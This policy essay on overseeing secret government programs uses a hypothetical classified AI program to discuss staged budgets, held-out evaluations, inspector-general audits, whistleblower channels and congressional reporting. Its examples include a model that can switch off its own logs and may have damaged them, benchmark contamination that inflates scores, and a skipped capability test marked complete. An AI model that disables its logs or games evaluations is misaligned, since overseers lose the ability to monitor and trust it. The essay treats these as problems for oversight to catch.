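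Outsiders cannot calculate how often secret programs fail, because they cannot count the failures and successes that are still secret. Agencies also have more reason to declassify a success like CORONA than an embarrassment. Programs can also disappear from public view partway through. Nextgov's *NRO cancels contracts for proposed space radar project* (2008) reported that the administration moved the budget for a radar satellite project from open Air Force accounts to classified ones about two years before cancelling it.

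The House Intelligence Committee, which sees more than the public, wrote that many major programs at the NRO, the NSA and the government's mapping agency had cost billions of dollars in overruns and delays. The Federation of American Scientists' *Two Reports Detail Halting Progress on Intel Reform* quotes the passage. The committee's statement suggests that the known failures were not rare, but it does not show that secret programs do worse than open ones.

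### Why AI is harder to check

Overseers can at least ask whether a stealth bomber flies and how much it weighs, because it has a specification, but a frontier model has no equivalent. Developers may know roughly how much better a model will predict text if they train it with more computing power, but not which useful or dangerous abilities it will gain. An agency that asks for "a decisive advantage" in AI could call almost any result a success.

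The budget is also hard to compare with progress. Engineers may abandon a training run after a month and learn something valuable, or finish it on schedule and get a disappointing model. An article in Just Security, a national security law publication, argues that fixed costs, schedules and milestones worked reasonably well for satellites and buildings but suit AI poorly, because failure is a normal part of developing it. The article proposes new measures that reward steady improvement and user feedback, formal briefings on important projects twice a year, and annual spending reviews. Under this proposal, funding could continue after some failures if the agency had spent the money as Congress directed.

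This would keep managers from hiding every failed experiment. But according to the article, less rigid measures could weaken Congress's control over money. Flexibility also went wrong in FIA, where managers met their cost targets for a while by lowering performance that overseers were not watching. Managers of an AI program could do this far more easily by changing the benchmark they use to measure progress. If the model does badly at finding flaws in software, they can report its improvement at summarizing documents instead. They may also train it, deliberately or by accident, on the questions they later use to test it.

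Flexible plans need at least one measure that the program doesn't control. The engineers can change their methods as often as they like, as long as someone outside the program decides what the model must be able to do and keeps the test questions from them.

### A spending plan for the example program

Suppose an agency asks for $6 billion over two and a half years to train a model that finds security flaws in government networks. GAO found that leading companies review the case for a new product at least every six months and hold off on their largest investments until they have a working design. The agency could follow the same principle by releasing the money in stages.

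| Month | Money released | What it pays for | What the program must show first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.3 billion | Data and small training runs | An independent cost estimate |
| 6 | $0.9 billion | A medium-sized model | Small models improve about as fast as forecast |
| 12 | $3.0 billion | The full training run | The medium model performs as forecast, and cannot switch off its logs |
| 24 | $1.2 billion | Use on real networks | The full model beats the best commercial one, and network staff find it useful |

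Short progress reviews would also take place at month 18 and in the final months. The agency's finance chief would hold the remaining $0.6 billion as a reserve and record every withdrawal, so overseers could see how much was left and where the rest had gone.

Outside the agency, CAISI and scientists from the Energy Department's laboratories would write 150 new tasks for each major test. These are held-out tests, meaning that neither the engineers nor the model has seen the questions. Before each one, the program's managers would put their forecast of the score in writing. A review would start automatically if any of these things happened:

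- The expected total cost rose more than 15% above the plan, the same increase in unit cost at which the Pentagon must notify Congress about a major weapon.
- The score differed from the forecast by more than 10 percentage points in either direction.
- The program's own benchmark and the outside test differed by more than 15 points.

At month 12, the program has spent $1.32 billion instead of the planned $1.2 billion, and its managers expect the total cost to exceed the plan by the same 10%. Judged on cost alone, the program would get its next $3 billion. The managers report that the medium model scores 82% on their own benchmark. They forecast that it would score 60% on the outside test, but it scores 44%. If its true success rate were 60%, its score would differ from 60% by more than about 8 points only one time in 20, so a 16-point shortfall is very unlikely to be due to chance.

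The review begins, and no one moves the $3 billion. The evaluators first give the same 150 tasks to a commercial model, which scores 63%, so the test was not unreasonably hard. They then search the training data and find many of the questions from the program's own benchmark. The model had probably memorized some of the answers, so the managers had learned very little from its 82% score.

The agency has now spent 22% of its original budget. It could stop, or it could use part of the reserve to clean the data, retrain the medium model and test it on 150 new tasks. Either choice might be reasonable. But if the evaluators and cost analysts had joined the access list only at month 12, the managers could dismiss them as Betti dismissed Christle.

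A score of 76% would also trigger a review. The managers might welcome the score, but it would mean they had underestimated their model and designed its safeguards for a weaker one.

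## Inspectors general and government auditors

Evaluators can show that the example program's model failed a test, but someone else usually has to find out whether the program's managers knew and kept quiet. In the US government, that job falls mainly to inspectors general, officials who audit and investigate an agency from inside and report to both its head and Congress. They can read records, question staff under oath and check accounts, but they can't order a program to stop. They make recommendations, and the agency decides whether to follow them. For example, the Pentagon's inspector general reported on problems with the NSA's Trailblazer program in 2004, and the NSA kept it going until 2006.

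### Access, and who can cut it off

The larger of the US intelligence community's 18 agencies and offices have their own inspectors general, and another, in the office of the director of national intelligence, covers the whole community. The law governing this post, the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, grants "direct access to all records" that relate to the programs it covers, and access to any employee, including contractors' employees. The level of classification or compartmentation "shall not, in and of itself" justify a refusal. The example program therefore couldn't turn away cleared auditors merely because their names were missing from its roster. The inspector general may also enter any place an intelligence agency occupies, after reasonable notice, and people who refuse to cooperate can lose their jobs or contracts.

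The words "in and of itself" still allow officials to refuse for other reasons, such as that a record is irrelevant or outside the office's authority, much as the Energy Department has done with the weapons plants' safety board. The inspector general can subpoena documents from a private company but not from a government agency. In the example program, the inspector general could subpoena the AI company's emails about the logging failure and have a court enforce the subpoena, but could only ask for the agency's emails and complain if the agency refused.

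The director of national intelligence can also stop an inquiry if the director finds this necessary to protect "vital national security interests". The director must explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days, and the inspector general may send them comments. The heads of the CIA, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security have similar powers over their own inspectors general. Such powers are reasonable, since an audit could expose an ongoing operation. But the director can also create special access programs, so the same person could approve a secret AI program and then stop an audit of it.

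### Christopher Fox's account

Christopher Fox, whom the Senate confirmed as the intelligence community's inspector general in October 2025, has given the most detailed recent account of how this access works. In his *Statement for the Record* (Fox, 2026), he told the House Intelligence Committee on June 24 that agencies routinely "delay, deter, deny". His office has no law enforcement powers, so it depends on the FBI and the Justice Department in cases that might be criminal.

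In one case, the office learned in February 2023 that an intelligence employee had bought illegal gun parts from a Chinese company. Its investigators waited 19 months for the Justice Department to decide not to prosecute, while the employee kept their job and clearance. In another, a contractor had searched 159 people's security files without permission. The investigators waited 16 months to coordinate with the FBI before they could interview the contractor, who then stayed in the intelligence community for another 15 months. A third investigation, into whether a former senior official had improperly lobbied for contracts, opened in March 2021, but investigators did not interview the official until December 2024.

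Delays like these would matter more in an AI program. A data center may overwrite its detailed logs after a few months, and within 16 months the engineers might have replaced the model that caused the problem.

Fox also described a dispute with another inspector general's office. In early 2026 his investigators asked that office whether it was reviewing a certain matter. It answered that it was unaware of any "responsive documents", although it had begun its own review of the matter eight days earlier.

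The office is small for its job. In its most recent six-month reporting period, it completed 11 investigations and eight preliminary reviews, issued five audit and inspection reports, handled 1,177 new hotline contacts, processed seven formal complaints of urgent concern, and recovered $58,757. At that rate it would issue ten reports a year, enough to cover each of the 18 agencies and offices about once every 22 months if they were spread evenly. The agencies' own inspectors general do much more, but they work for the organizations they examine.

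Fox was asking Congress for more power, so he had reason to choose cases that made his office look weak. Aaron Lukas, an official from the director's office, was also due to testify, according to Legis1 (2026), but the hearing was closed, and the agencies Fox criticized do not seem to have replied publicly. It is hard to know whether they would dispute the facts or only the motives he attributed to them.

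### The Parity Act

Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House committee, already agreed with him. Crawford and Senator Chuck Grassley had introduced a bill on June 9 to give Fox's office the law enforcement powers that 25 other inspectors general have. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) said that the Justice Department declines to investigate more than 75% of the office's referrals, partly because secrecy makes it hard to build a case. The committee gave no comparable figure for other inspectors general, so it is unclear how unusual this is.

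The Intelligence Community Inspector General Parity Act of 2026 is a very short bill that extends to Fox's office an existing section of law that lets the attorney general authorize an inspector general's agents to carry guns, make arrests, and obtain and carry out search warrants. With these powers, the agents could have seized evidence about the gun parts much sooner. But prosecutors would still have decided whether to bring charges, so the wait for that decision might have been just as long.

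Fox expects the bill to let his office compel testimony as well. The section that the bill extends has no explicit provision for this, although criminal investigators can ask prosecutors to call witnesses before a grand jury. The bill also wouldn't let the office subpoena government agencies, and it wouldn't limit the director's power to stop an inquiry. The powers it grants would help most in cases of fraud, theft or deliberate destruction of evidence, and less if the example program's managers had broken no law and were merely slow to hand over an embarrassing test result.

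Fox argued that an inspector general with such powers could have caught earlier abuses sooner, including MKULTRA, the CIA's drug experiments, often on people who did not know about them. But the CIA's own inspector general examined MKULTRA in 1963 and objected to testing on unwitting people. Another criticized the agency's interrogation program in 2004, and neither needed the power to make arrests. Both reports stayed secret for years, which suggests that how an inspector general's findings are handled can matter as much as the power to investigate.

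The committee has also put the new powers into its intelligence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that the bill would forbid intelligence agencies from concealing financial information from the intelligence committees.

### Obstruction at Homeland Security

A department can hinder its inspector general without formally stopping an investigation. In early 2026 Senator Tammy Duckworth revealed that lawyers at the Department of Homeland Security had reminded its inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, of the secretary's power to halt his investigations. She wrote that no secretary had ever used that power or threatened to. The department's general counsel, James Percival, replied that neither he nor the secretary, Kristi Noem, had tried to stop any investigation. He had asked for a list of all investigations so that Noem could consider whether stopping one might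 ever be appropriate, The Hill (2026) reported.

On March 2 Cuffari told Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed the work" of his office, as quoted in a letter to him from Welch and Blumenthal (2026). Percival had told him to justify his requests for records under "six distinct variables", which Cuffari said did not come from the Inspector General Act. Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* quotes his complaint that the department's intransigence was impeding a criminal investigation "with national security implications".

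Percival's concern was reasonable if, as he suggested, Cuffari wanted unlimited real-time access to every computer system in the department, but Cuffari denied asking for that. The dispute also shows why officials may prefer delay to a formal refusal. A secretary has to account for stopping an investigation, but the department can still claim to be cooperating when its lawyer asks for a sixth justification.

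### The dismissals of January 2025

Presidents can also replace the inspector general. On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, CBS News reported. They were notified in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal, and Trump gave neither. Government Executive (2025) reported that the White House called the officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

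Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them. She found that they had not suffered the kind of harm that justifies reinstatement, because Trump could have given the required notice and dismissed them again 30 days later. She postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission. On June 29, 2026, the Court reversed a lower court's judgment in the commissioner's favor (Supreme Court, 2026). By late July the inspectors general and the government were both preparing to ask Reyes for a final ruling without a trial.

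A president must also give 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing the intelligence community's inspector general. If a president ignored this requirement to protect a secret AI program, the inspector general might eventually win back pay, but probably wouldn't return in time to finish auditing the program.

The offices have also shrunk. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department had 19% fewer staff in May 2026 than in December 2024. In the six months to March 2026, these offices issued on average 15% fewer audits and 25% fewer investigative reports than in the same months of 2020 to 2024. A 43-day government shutdown during that period probably explains some of the drop. The figures leave out the CIA and the director of national intelligence's office, so they are weak evidence about the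 inspectors general most likely to audit a secret AI program.

Some of the replacements have close ties to the people they oversee. Katz and Alms (2026) report in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* that the new inspector general at Veterans Affairs had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary. House Republicans have proposed abolishing the council that trains inspectors general and investigates complaints against them. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* that supporters cite an audit that found the council often missed requirements in those investigations.

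Even so, a new appointee can produce unwelcome facts. Goldsmith (2026), in *Inspectors General Live!*, describes a September report in which Platte Moring, whom Trump had nominated as the Pentagon's inspector general, said that the war with Iran had left the military short of munitions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had denied this. Goldsmith's main explanation is that a law requires quarterly reports on long overseas operations, so Moring did not have to decide whether to start an inquiry. Congress could likewise require regular reports on every secret program that trains a frontier model.

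### What auditors have examined on AI

The clearest public example of an AI audit in an intelligence organization was a check on AI adoption and had little to do with safety. Congress passed a law in 2022 to make intelligence agencies adopt AI faster, and told their inspectors general to check whether they were complying. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration* (2024) found that the department's intelligence office had met one of the 13 requirements that applied to it. Most of the others depended on policies and guidance that the director of national intelligence had not yet issued.

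The auditors also found that the office had outdated computers and too few people who understood AI. Its chief information officer had no experience deploying AI and planned to rely on ordinary security controls. The auditors recommended that the office finish an overdue report to Congress, seek the money it needed and train its officials, and its managers agreed.

These findings were useful, but the audit consisted of interviews and a document review. Auditors using these methods in the example program might confirm that a logging policy existed but never learn that the model could switch off the logs. The audit also excluded AI that the department's national laboratories develop with other intelligence agencies' money, so it would not have covered the example program's model if the agency had hired a laboratory to train it.

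In 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general found that military organizations and contractors were not consistently protecting the data they used for AI. No inspector general appears to have tested the safety of a frontier model in a public audit. One could have done so in a classified audit, but the staffing problems that the Energy Department's auditors described suggest that few offices could run such a test without outside help.

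### The Government Accountability Office

GAO works for Congress, so no agency head can fire its auditors or cancel their work. It has staff with security clearances and has closely examined secret programs, including the Navy's reactor designs and the A-12 bomber. Agencies generally have to give it the records it requests, and it can sue those that refuse.

Intelligence is the main exception. GAO cannot sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It gave up auditing the CIA in the early 1960s because the agency would not let it see enough, and in 2001 it told Congress that its access to the CIA was still very limited. The Justice Department has argued that the intelligence committees, not GAO, are responsible for reviewing intelligence activities. The argument has some merit, since each additional reader increases the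 risk of a leak, but the committees have far fewer auditors than GAO.

Congress tried to settle the question of the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) access in 2010 by ordering the director of national intelligence to write rules for it. Under the resulting directive, issued in 2011, agencies must cooperate and may not refuse a request just because intelligence money pays for the program. But the directive also generally denies GAO information about core intelligence work, such as collection, analysis and funding. An agency could easily say that an AI model that helps its analysts is part of that work.

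GAO's access to the example program would therefore depend heavily on which agency ran it. GAO would have a good chance of seeing the test records at the Energy Department but might see almost nothing of the same work at the CIA. Congress could remove the difference by giving GAO access to any program that trains a frontier model, whichever agency pays for it. Members would also have to request audits. In 2008 the head of GAO told senators that GAO still had office space at the NSA but did not use it because Congress was not requesting any work there.

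### Auditing the example program

If an engineer told the intelligence community's inspector general that managers knew a model could switch off its logs and trained a larger version anyway, the office could follow a 60-day schedule.

| Day | What the auditors do | Possible sign of obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Order the agency and the company to preserve logs, messages and saved copies of the model | Records disappear after the order arrives |
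| 3 | Two auditors enter all ten compartments | Managers offer a briefing instead, or admit them to one compartment at a time |
| 14 | Borrowed engineers begin work | Security officials raise doubts only about the people with technical skill |
| 20 | Engineers repeat the logging test on the saved model | The program supplies a newer model, or no computing power |
| 30 | Auditors interview staff without their managers | Witnesses give the same answer in the same words |
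| 60 | The report goes to the director and the intelligence committees | The agency is still reviewing the draft for secrets |

Auditors should issue the preservation order before they request access, because managers will learn of the audit from the request. They should copy the logs to storage that neither the program nor its model can alter. Since the model may have damaged the logs, they should also collect records it could not reach, such as those of the building's electricity use. If the machines drew full power for six hours that have no logs, the model or someone else was using them.

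Only two auditors need access to every compartment, which limits what a spy in the office could steal. The law lets the inspector general hire outside experts, but it caps the pay of individual consultants at the daily rate of a senior civil servant, roughly $600, which is far less than a leading AI company pays. The cap does not apply to contracts with other organizations. Engineers from an Energy Department laboratory might be a better choice because many already have clearances, but only if their laboratory has no part in the program.

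The law sets no deadline for handing over records, so the inspector general should set one of five working days for each request. The inspector general would report the first missed deadline to the agency's head, a second, five working days later, to the director of national intelligence, and a third to the intelligence committees. The law already requires a report to the committees when the inspector general cannot get important documents "after exhausting all possible alternatives". Because that could take a year, the inspector general should announce at the start that three missed deadlines will count as exhausting them.

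The inspector general should not wait until day 60 to report a dangerous result. If the engineers confirm on day 20 that the model can still switch off its logs, the inspector general must report this serious problem to the director immediately, and the director must pass the report to the committees within seven days.

Any one of the signs in the table could have an innocent explanation. Security officers do find real problems with clearances, and engineers who attended the same meeting may describe it the same way. A pattern across many requests is better evidence. If the program takes four days on average to produce budgets and training schedules but 30 days to produce incident reports, a staff shortage probably explains little of the delay. The inspector general should also require a named official to sign each answer and confirm that the search was complete, because that is harder to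 do than to say one is unaware of any responsive documents.

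## Protecting people who report problems

An inspector general is most likely to hear about a failure in the example program from someone who works there. Since telling journalists could lead to prison, that person needs a lawful way to report the problem and protection from managers who want to hide it.

### The route to the intelligence committees

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets people in intelligence work take an "urgent concern", the legal category for serious complaints about intelligence activities, to Congress through an inspector general. Despite its name, the act originally protected nobody from reprisals, according to DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, a history for Congress. Many employees would tell a supervisor first, but this doesn't start the formal process. Under the current U.S. Code, the process has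 four steps:

1. The employee gives the intelligence community's inspector general a written complaint and confirms that they intend to take it to Congress. Contractors' employees and former employees can do this too.
2. Within 14 days of that confirmation, the inspector general decides whether the complaint appears credible, then sends the decision and the complaint to the director of national intelligence.
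3. The director has seven days to forward them to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments.
4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may contact the committees directly. The employee must first notify the director, through the inspector general, then obtain and follow the director's instructions on how to do this securely.

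Staff at the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies can use a parallel procedure through the Pentagon's inspector general, who notifies the head of the department.

The employee may tell any member or staffer of the intelligence committees that they have filed a complaint and when they filed it, so the committees can start asking about it before they know its contents. Since December 2024, the law has also treated a proper disclosure to an inspector general as authorized even if the employee had no right to see the information. An engineer in the example program who came across a worrying file from another compartment could therefore report it to an inspector general.

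The fourth step is the weakest because the director has no deadline for giving the instructions, and no court can review what the director or the inspector general does.

### Dismissal and loss of clearance

The U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* bars managers from firing, demoting or transferring intelligence employees, or threatening to, because of a lawful disclosure. The ban has covered contractors' employees since 2018. A contractor can't excuse a reprisal by saying the agency asked for it, unless the agency gave a binding order it had the authority to give. But Congress left enforcement to the president. The ban also does not apply if an agency head uses special powers to dismiss someone "in the interest of the United States" and tells the intelligence committees within 30 days.

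An agency can also end a career by revoking an employee's clearance. A 2014 law forbids doing this in reprisal for a disclosure, and employees can appeal within the agency. If they lose, they can ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case within 180 days. DeVine notes that the agency must consider the panel's recommendation but does not have to accept it. The agency can also defend its decision by showing that it would probably have done the same without the disclosure. The employee cannot sue, so the agency accused of the reprisal usually has the final say.

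### Whether a skipped test is an urgent concern

Suppose the example program's plan requires engineers to test, before the full training run, whether the model can break into other computers. The records mark the test as complete, but one engineer finds no results and no sign that the machines ever ran it.

The law defines an urgent concern as a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or executive order, or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. It must be a matter of national security and not "a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters". False statements to Congress about important facts and reprisals for reporting an urgent concern also count.

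Training a model would probably count as an intelligence activity if an intelligence agency did it for its own work, but this is less clear if the Energy Department or an ordinary military office ran the program. An agency lawyer might argue that the training is research instead, and officials have read "intelligence activity" narrowly before. In 2019 an intelligence employee complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the Justice Department's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that the phone call was unrelated to an intelligence activity under the director's authority. Congress has since removed the requirement that the activity be under the director's authority and made inspectors general the only executive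 branch officials who can decide what is urgent.

The rest depends on what the engineer can show.

| What happened | Is it an urgent concern? |
|---|---|
| Managers told the intelligence committees that the model had passed the test | Almost certainly, as a false statement to Congress |
| Managers skipped a required test and marked it complete | Probably, as a serious deficiency |
| Managers waived the test in writing and gave technical reasons | Doubtful; it looks like a disagreement between colleagues |
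| Nobody had ever required the test | Unlikely, unless there is other evidence that the model is dangerous |

Many AI safety disputes would fall into the last two rows, because experts disagree about which tests are necessary. NSPM-11 requires agencies to make sure their AI is controllable but does not name this test. The agency could make complaints much easier to judge by listing the required tests in the program's founding documents and naming the official who may waive each one.

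### Fifty-two complaints in five years

Fox said in his June 2026 statement that his office had received 52 urgent concern complaints over the past five fiscal years, or about ten a year. It processed seven in the six months to March 2026, a slightly higher rate but too few complaints to show a trend. The totals leave out complaints made only to other inspectors general and can't show whether serious problems are rare or employees distrust the process.

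When Fox took over the office, he reviewed how it had handled these complaints and found "systemic delays and coordination problems". One complaint from January 2026 shows how little an inspector general may know after 14 days. It began when a private citizen accused someone at an intelligence agency of a crime. Staff in the office of the director of national intelligence alerted that agency and shared a draft memo, which later leaked to the press. The agency's security officers then investigated only the staff who had passed on the warning, although officials later admitted they knew they lacked the authority to do so alone.

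The January complaint concerned the agency's handling of the affair, which the agency's own inspector general's office was already reviewing without telling Fox. When the 14 days ran out, Fox had to decide whether the complaint was credible, though he was not confident that his team had the necessary evidence. This is his account, and he has not publicly named the agency, so nobody can check it against the agency's version.

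The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint about the skipped test appears credible. The program's computing records should show within a few days whether the test ever ran, even if they can't show whether the model would have passed it. The inspector general doesn't have to find engineers with clearances and run the test again, which would make the deadline even harder to meet.

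### Thomas Drake and the Trailblazer complaint

Drake, the senior NSA official who helped the Pentagon inspector general's inquiry into Trailblazer, said he had also taken his concerns to his superiors and to congressional investigators. He later began talking to a reporter at The Baltimore Sun, which published articles in 2006 about mismanagement at the NSA. He said he gave her only unclassified information.

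In July 2007, FBI agents searched the homes of four people behind the original complaint about Trailblazer: Diane Roark, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis. The agents were looking for the source of a different leak, to The New York Times. Prosecutors never charged any of the four. Agents searched Drake's home that November, and in 2010 a grand jury indicted him on ten counts, five of them for keeping classified documents. He faced up to 35 years in prison.

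Prosecutors argued that Drake had broken his promise to protect secrets, taken documents home and lied to investigators. They did not charge him with complaining to the inspector general or with giving secrets to the reporter. Drake's lawyers said that some of the papers came from his work with the inspector general and that others were not properly classified. The case collapsed in June 2011, days before the trial, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a government computer. A judge sentenced him to a year's probation and community service. By then he had lost his career and was working in an Apple store.

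John Crane, a former senior official in the Pentagon inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues had revealed complainants' identities to the Justice Department and destroyed records that could have helped Drake. In 2016 the federal office that handles whistleblower disclosures sought an investigation of his claims, but the outcome does not seem to be public.

Drake's case is a poor test of the official channel because he was in contact with a reporter. The experience of the other four is more troubling because they had complained through that channel and agents searched their homes anyway. The engineer in the example program should not take any documents home, even as evidence. A list of file names and locations would be safer, and an inspector general can collect the originals.

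### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

In spring 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint about Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. Whistleblower Aid (2026), the nonprofit that represents the employee, dates the complaint to mid-April, while other accounts date it to May. The complaint alleged that, for political purposes, someone had restricted a highly classified report and an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime.

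Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true. On June 9 she found the first allegation not credible and said she could not assess the second. The employee could then go to the committees directly, and had already asked for Gabbard's security instructions on June 6. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) reports that the inspector general's office asked for the instructions at least once a month after that. The instructions had not arrived by early February 2026, when The Wall Street Journal revealed the complaint's existence. Within about a day, officials showed the complaint to the Gang of Eight, which consists of the party leaders in Congress and the senior members of its intelligence committees.

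Gabbard's office denied any wrongdoing and said the complaint contained so many classified details that it needed a long legal and security review. Gabbard had told Fox in December that she did not know the employee was still waiting. Fox, who had been Gabbard's senior adviser before he became inspector general, wrote that he would not have called the complaint urgent but respected Johnson's decision. He said the intelligence report behind the complaint was the most sensitive his office had ever received in such a complaint. Klepper (2026) reported in *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* that Tom Cotton and Rick Crawford, the Republican chairmen of the two committees, dismissed the complaint as an attack on Gabbard.

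Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on Cotton's committee, called the delay "an effort to try to bury this whistleblower complaint". Warner said the law allowed 21 days, the total for the second and third steps. *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), from Warner's office, shows that the employee still had no instructions on February 24. The administration had also refused to show the Gang of Eight the full intelligence report, citing executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications confidential.

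The complaint may well have been weak, though the public cannot judge it. Weakness would not justify the delay, because the fourth step exists for complaints that an inspector general does not believe. The complaint's sensitivity might explain a few weeks of careful handling, but it does not explain eight months well, since the employee had asked only how to speak to the committees securely.

The law also required the person the complaint was about to write the instructions. Under the parallel procedure, a department head must return a complaint that creates a conflict of interest for them, so that it can go through someone else. The procedure Johnson used has no such rule for the director of national intelligence. The same conflict would arise if the engineer in the example program accused the director of approving the skipped test.

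### The seven-day rule in S. 4615

Cotton's committee has since proposed a fix in S. 4615, its intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027. Section 306 would require an inspector general to give an employee security guidance within seven days of learning that the employee intends to contact the committees, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. Under this rule, the employee who complained about Gabbard would have had instructions by June 13, 2025. The rule would also make inspectors general responsible for the guidance, so a director could no longer block a complaint by failing to issue it. Inspectors general could easily meet the deadline by preparing standard instructions that name a secure room and a contact on each committee's staff.

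Section 608 might help people in the position of Drake's colleagues. It would require an intelligence agency's top lawyer to tell the committees whenever the agency refers a current or former intelligence employee to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. The committees could then check whether that person had recently filed a complaint.

The committee sent the bill to the full Senate in August 2026, and it does not appear to have become law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, members will have to introduce it again.

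### What staff at AI companies can do

People who do unclassified work at AI companies have fewer rules to follow before they speak, and stronger remedies if their employer punishes them. California's 2025 frontier AI law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover many more workers. It does not appear to have passed either, and faces the same January deadline.

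| | California's law | Proposed federal act | Classified intelligence work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees who work on serious safety risks | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic dangers and violations of the AI law | Violations of federal law, dangers to the public, and weak protection against theft | Violations of law, mismanagement, waste, abuse and dangers to the public |
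| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Federal regulators, Congress, managers | Supervisors, inspectors general, the intelligence committees |
| Who decides a reprisal claim | A court | The Labor Department or a court | The agency, after a review by inspectors general |

California's law would do little for an engineer in the example program. It excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, and the engineer could commit a crime by telling the state attorney general about the skipped test. The federal bill would help people who do unclassified work, but it does not set up a secure way to report classified information. An engineer who moved from a company's public models to its classified ones would keep the right to report a danger but lose the right to ask a court for their job back.

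### The risk of leaks

The main argument against wider channels is that every additional reader could leak the secret or become a target for spies. A complaint about an AI model might describe how to get past its safeguards. Such material can spread quickly, as in Fox's January case, where the draft memo reached at least three other government bodies before it leaked. Easier access to Congress would also help employees who mainly want to damage a policy or a boss they dislike, which is what Cotton and Crawford thought had happened to Gabbard.

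Blocked channels can also lead to leaks. DeVine points out that employees who distrust the official process may be more likely to go outside it. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who gave a huge number of secret documents to journalists in 2013, said that the official channels did not protect contractors. He was partly right, because contractors had no specific protection from reprisals until 2018, although they could use the 1998 procedure. Still, many of the documents had nothing to do with the surveillance he objected to, so a better channel might not have stopped him.

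*Tulsi Gabbard's hypocritical chokehold on whistleblowers*, from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, argues that press coverage forced officials to share the complaint about Gabbard with Congress. The timing supports this, although Gabbard had promised in December to provide the instructions. Other employees could easily conclude that they would get faster results from a newspaper than from an inspector general.

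Most of the risk of a leak comes from how many people read a complaint and how much detail it contains, so a faster process need not make leaks more likely. An engineer could tell the inspector general that a required test never took place, and give its name and the date, without describing how the model works. One cleared staffer from each party on each intelligence committee could read that complaint within a week. If they needed to know more about the model, they could visit the program and read its records there.

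## Informing Congress

A committee staffer who reads the engineer's complaint about the skipped test may never have heard of the example program. Several laws determine who in Congress learns about secret programs, and which one applies depends mainly on who runs the program and how the agency's lawyers categorize it.

### Who learns about a secret program

The House and Senate intelligence committees have the broadest right to information. The president must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including major planned ones, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes federal law. Officials can't withhold information from the committees by calling it an unauthorized disclosure, but they don't need the committees' approval to go ahead with an activity. Since 2022, an intelligence agency has also had to notify the committees before it creates its own restricted-access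 program.

A separate rule covers covert actions, which are attempts to influence conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must approve each one in a written finding and normally report it to both committees before the action begins. In "extraordinary circumstances" the president may tell only the Gang of Eight, an option that *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (Cumming, 2010) dates to 1980. The other committee members then get a general description of the finding. After 180 days, the president must either show them the finding or send the eight leaders new reasons for withholding it, and can keep withholding it indefinitely this way.

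The Pentagon must notify the armed services and appropriations committees 30 days before it starts a special access program. The defense secretary can leave details out of the required reports and give those details only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee and of the two defense spending subcommittees, at most 12 people. Officials call such programs "waived." A note in the U.S. Code indicates that the requirement to send yearly reports on special access programs ended in 2021, but the 30-day notice requirement did not.

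NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, has similar rules, but its head can waive even the 30-day wait, according to the U.S. Code. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* applies to programs that no other reporting law covers, including any "established at the direction of the President". Only the four party leaders in Congress hear about these programs.

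The table applies these laws to the example program under different sponsors.

| Who runs the program | Who in Congress hears of it | Smallest group that may get the details |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence agency | Both intelligence committees | The law names none, but agencies have sometimes told only the committees' leaders |
| An intelligence agency, as a covert action | Both intelligence committees | Eight leaders |
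| The Pentagon | Armed services and appropriations committees | At most 12 senior members |
| NNSA | Armed services and appropriations committees | At most 12 senior members, perhaps without the 30-day wait |
| A new White House office | Four party leaders | Four party leaders |

The model, the engineers and the danger could be the same in every row. A president could therefore do much to keep the program from Congress, without breaking any law, by choosing its sponsor.

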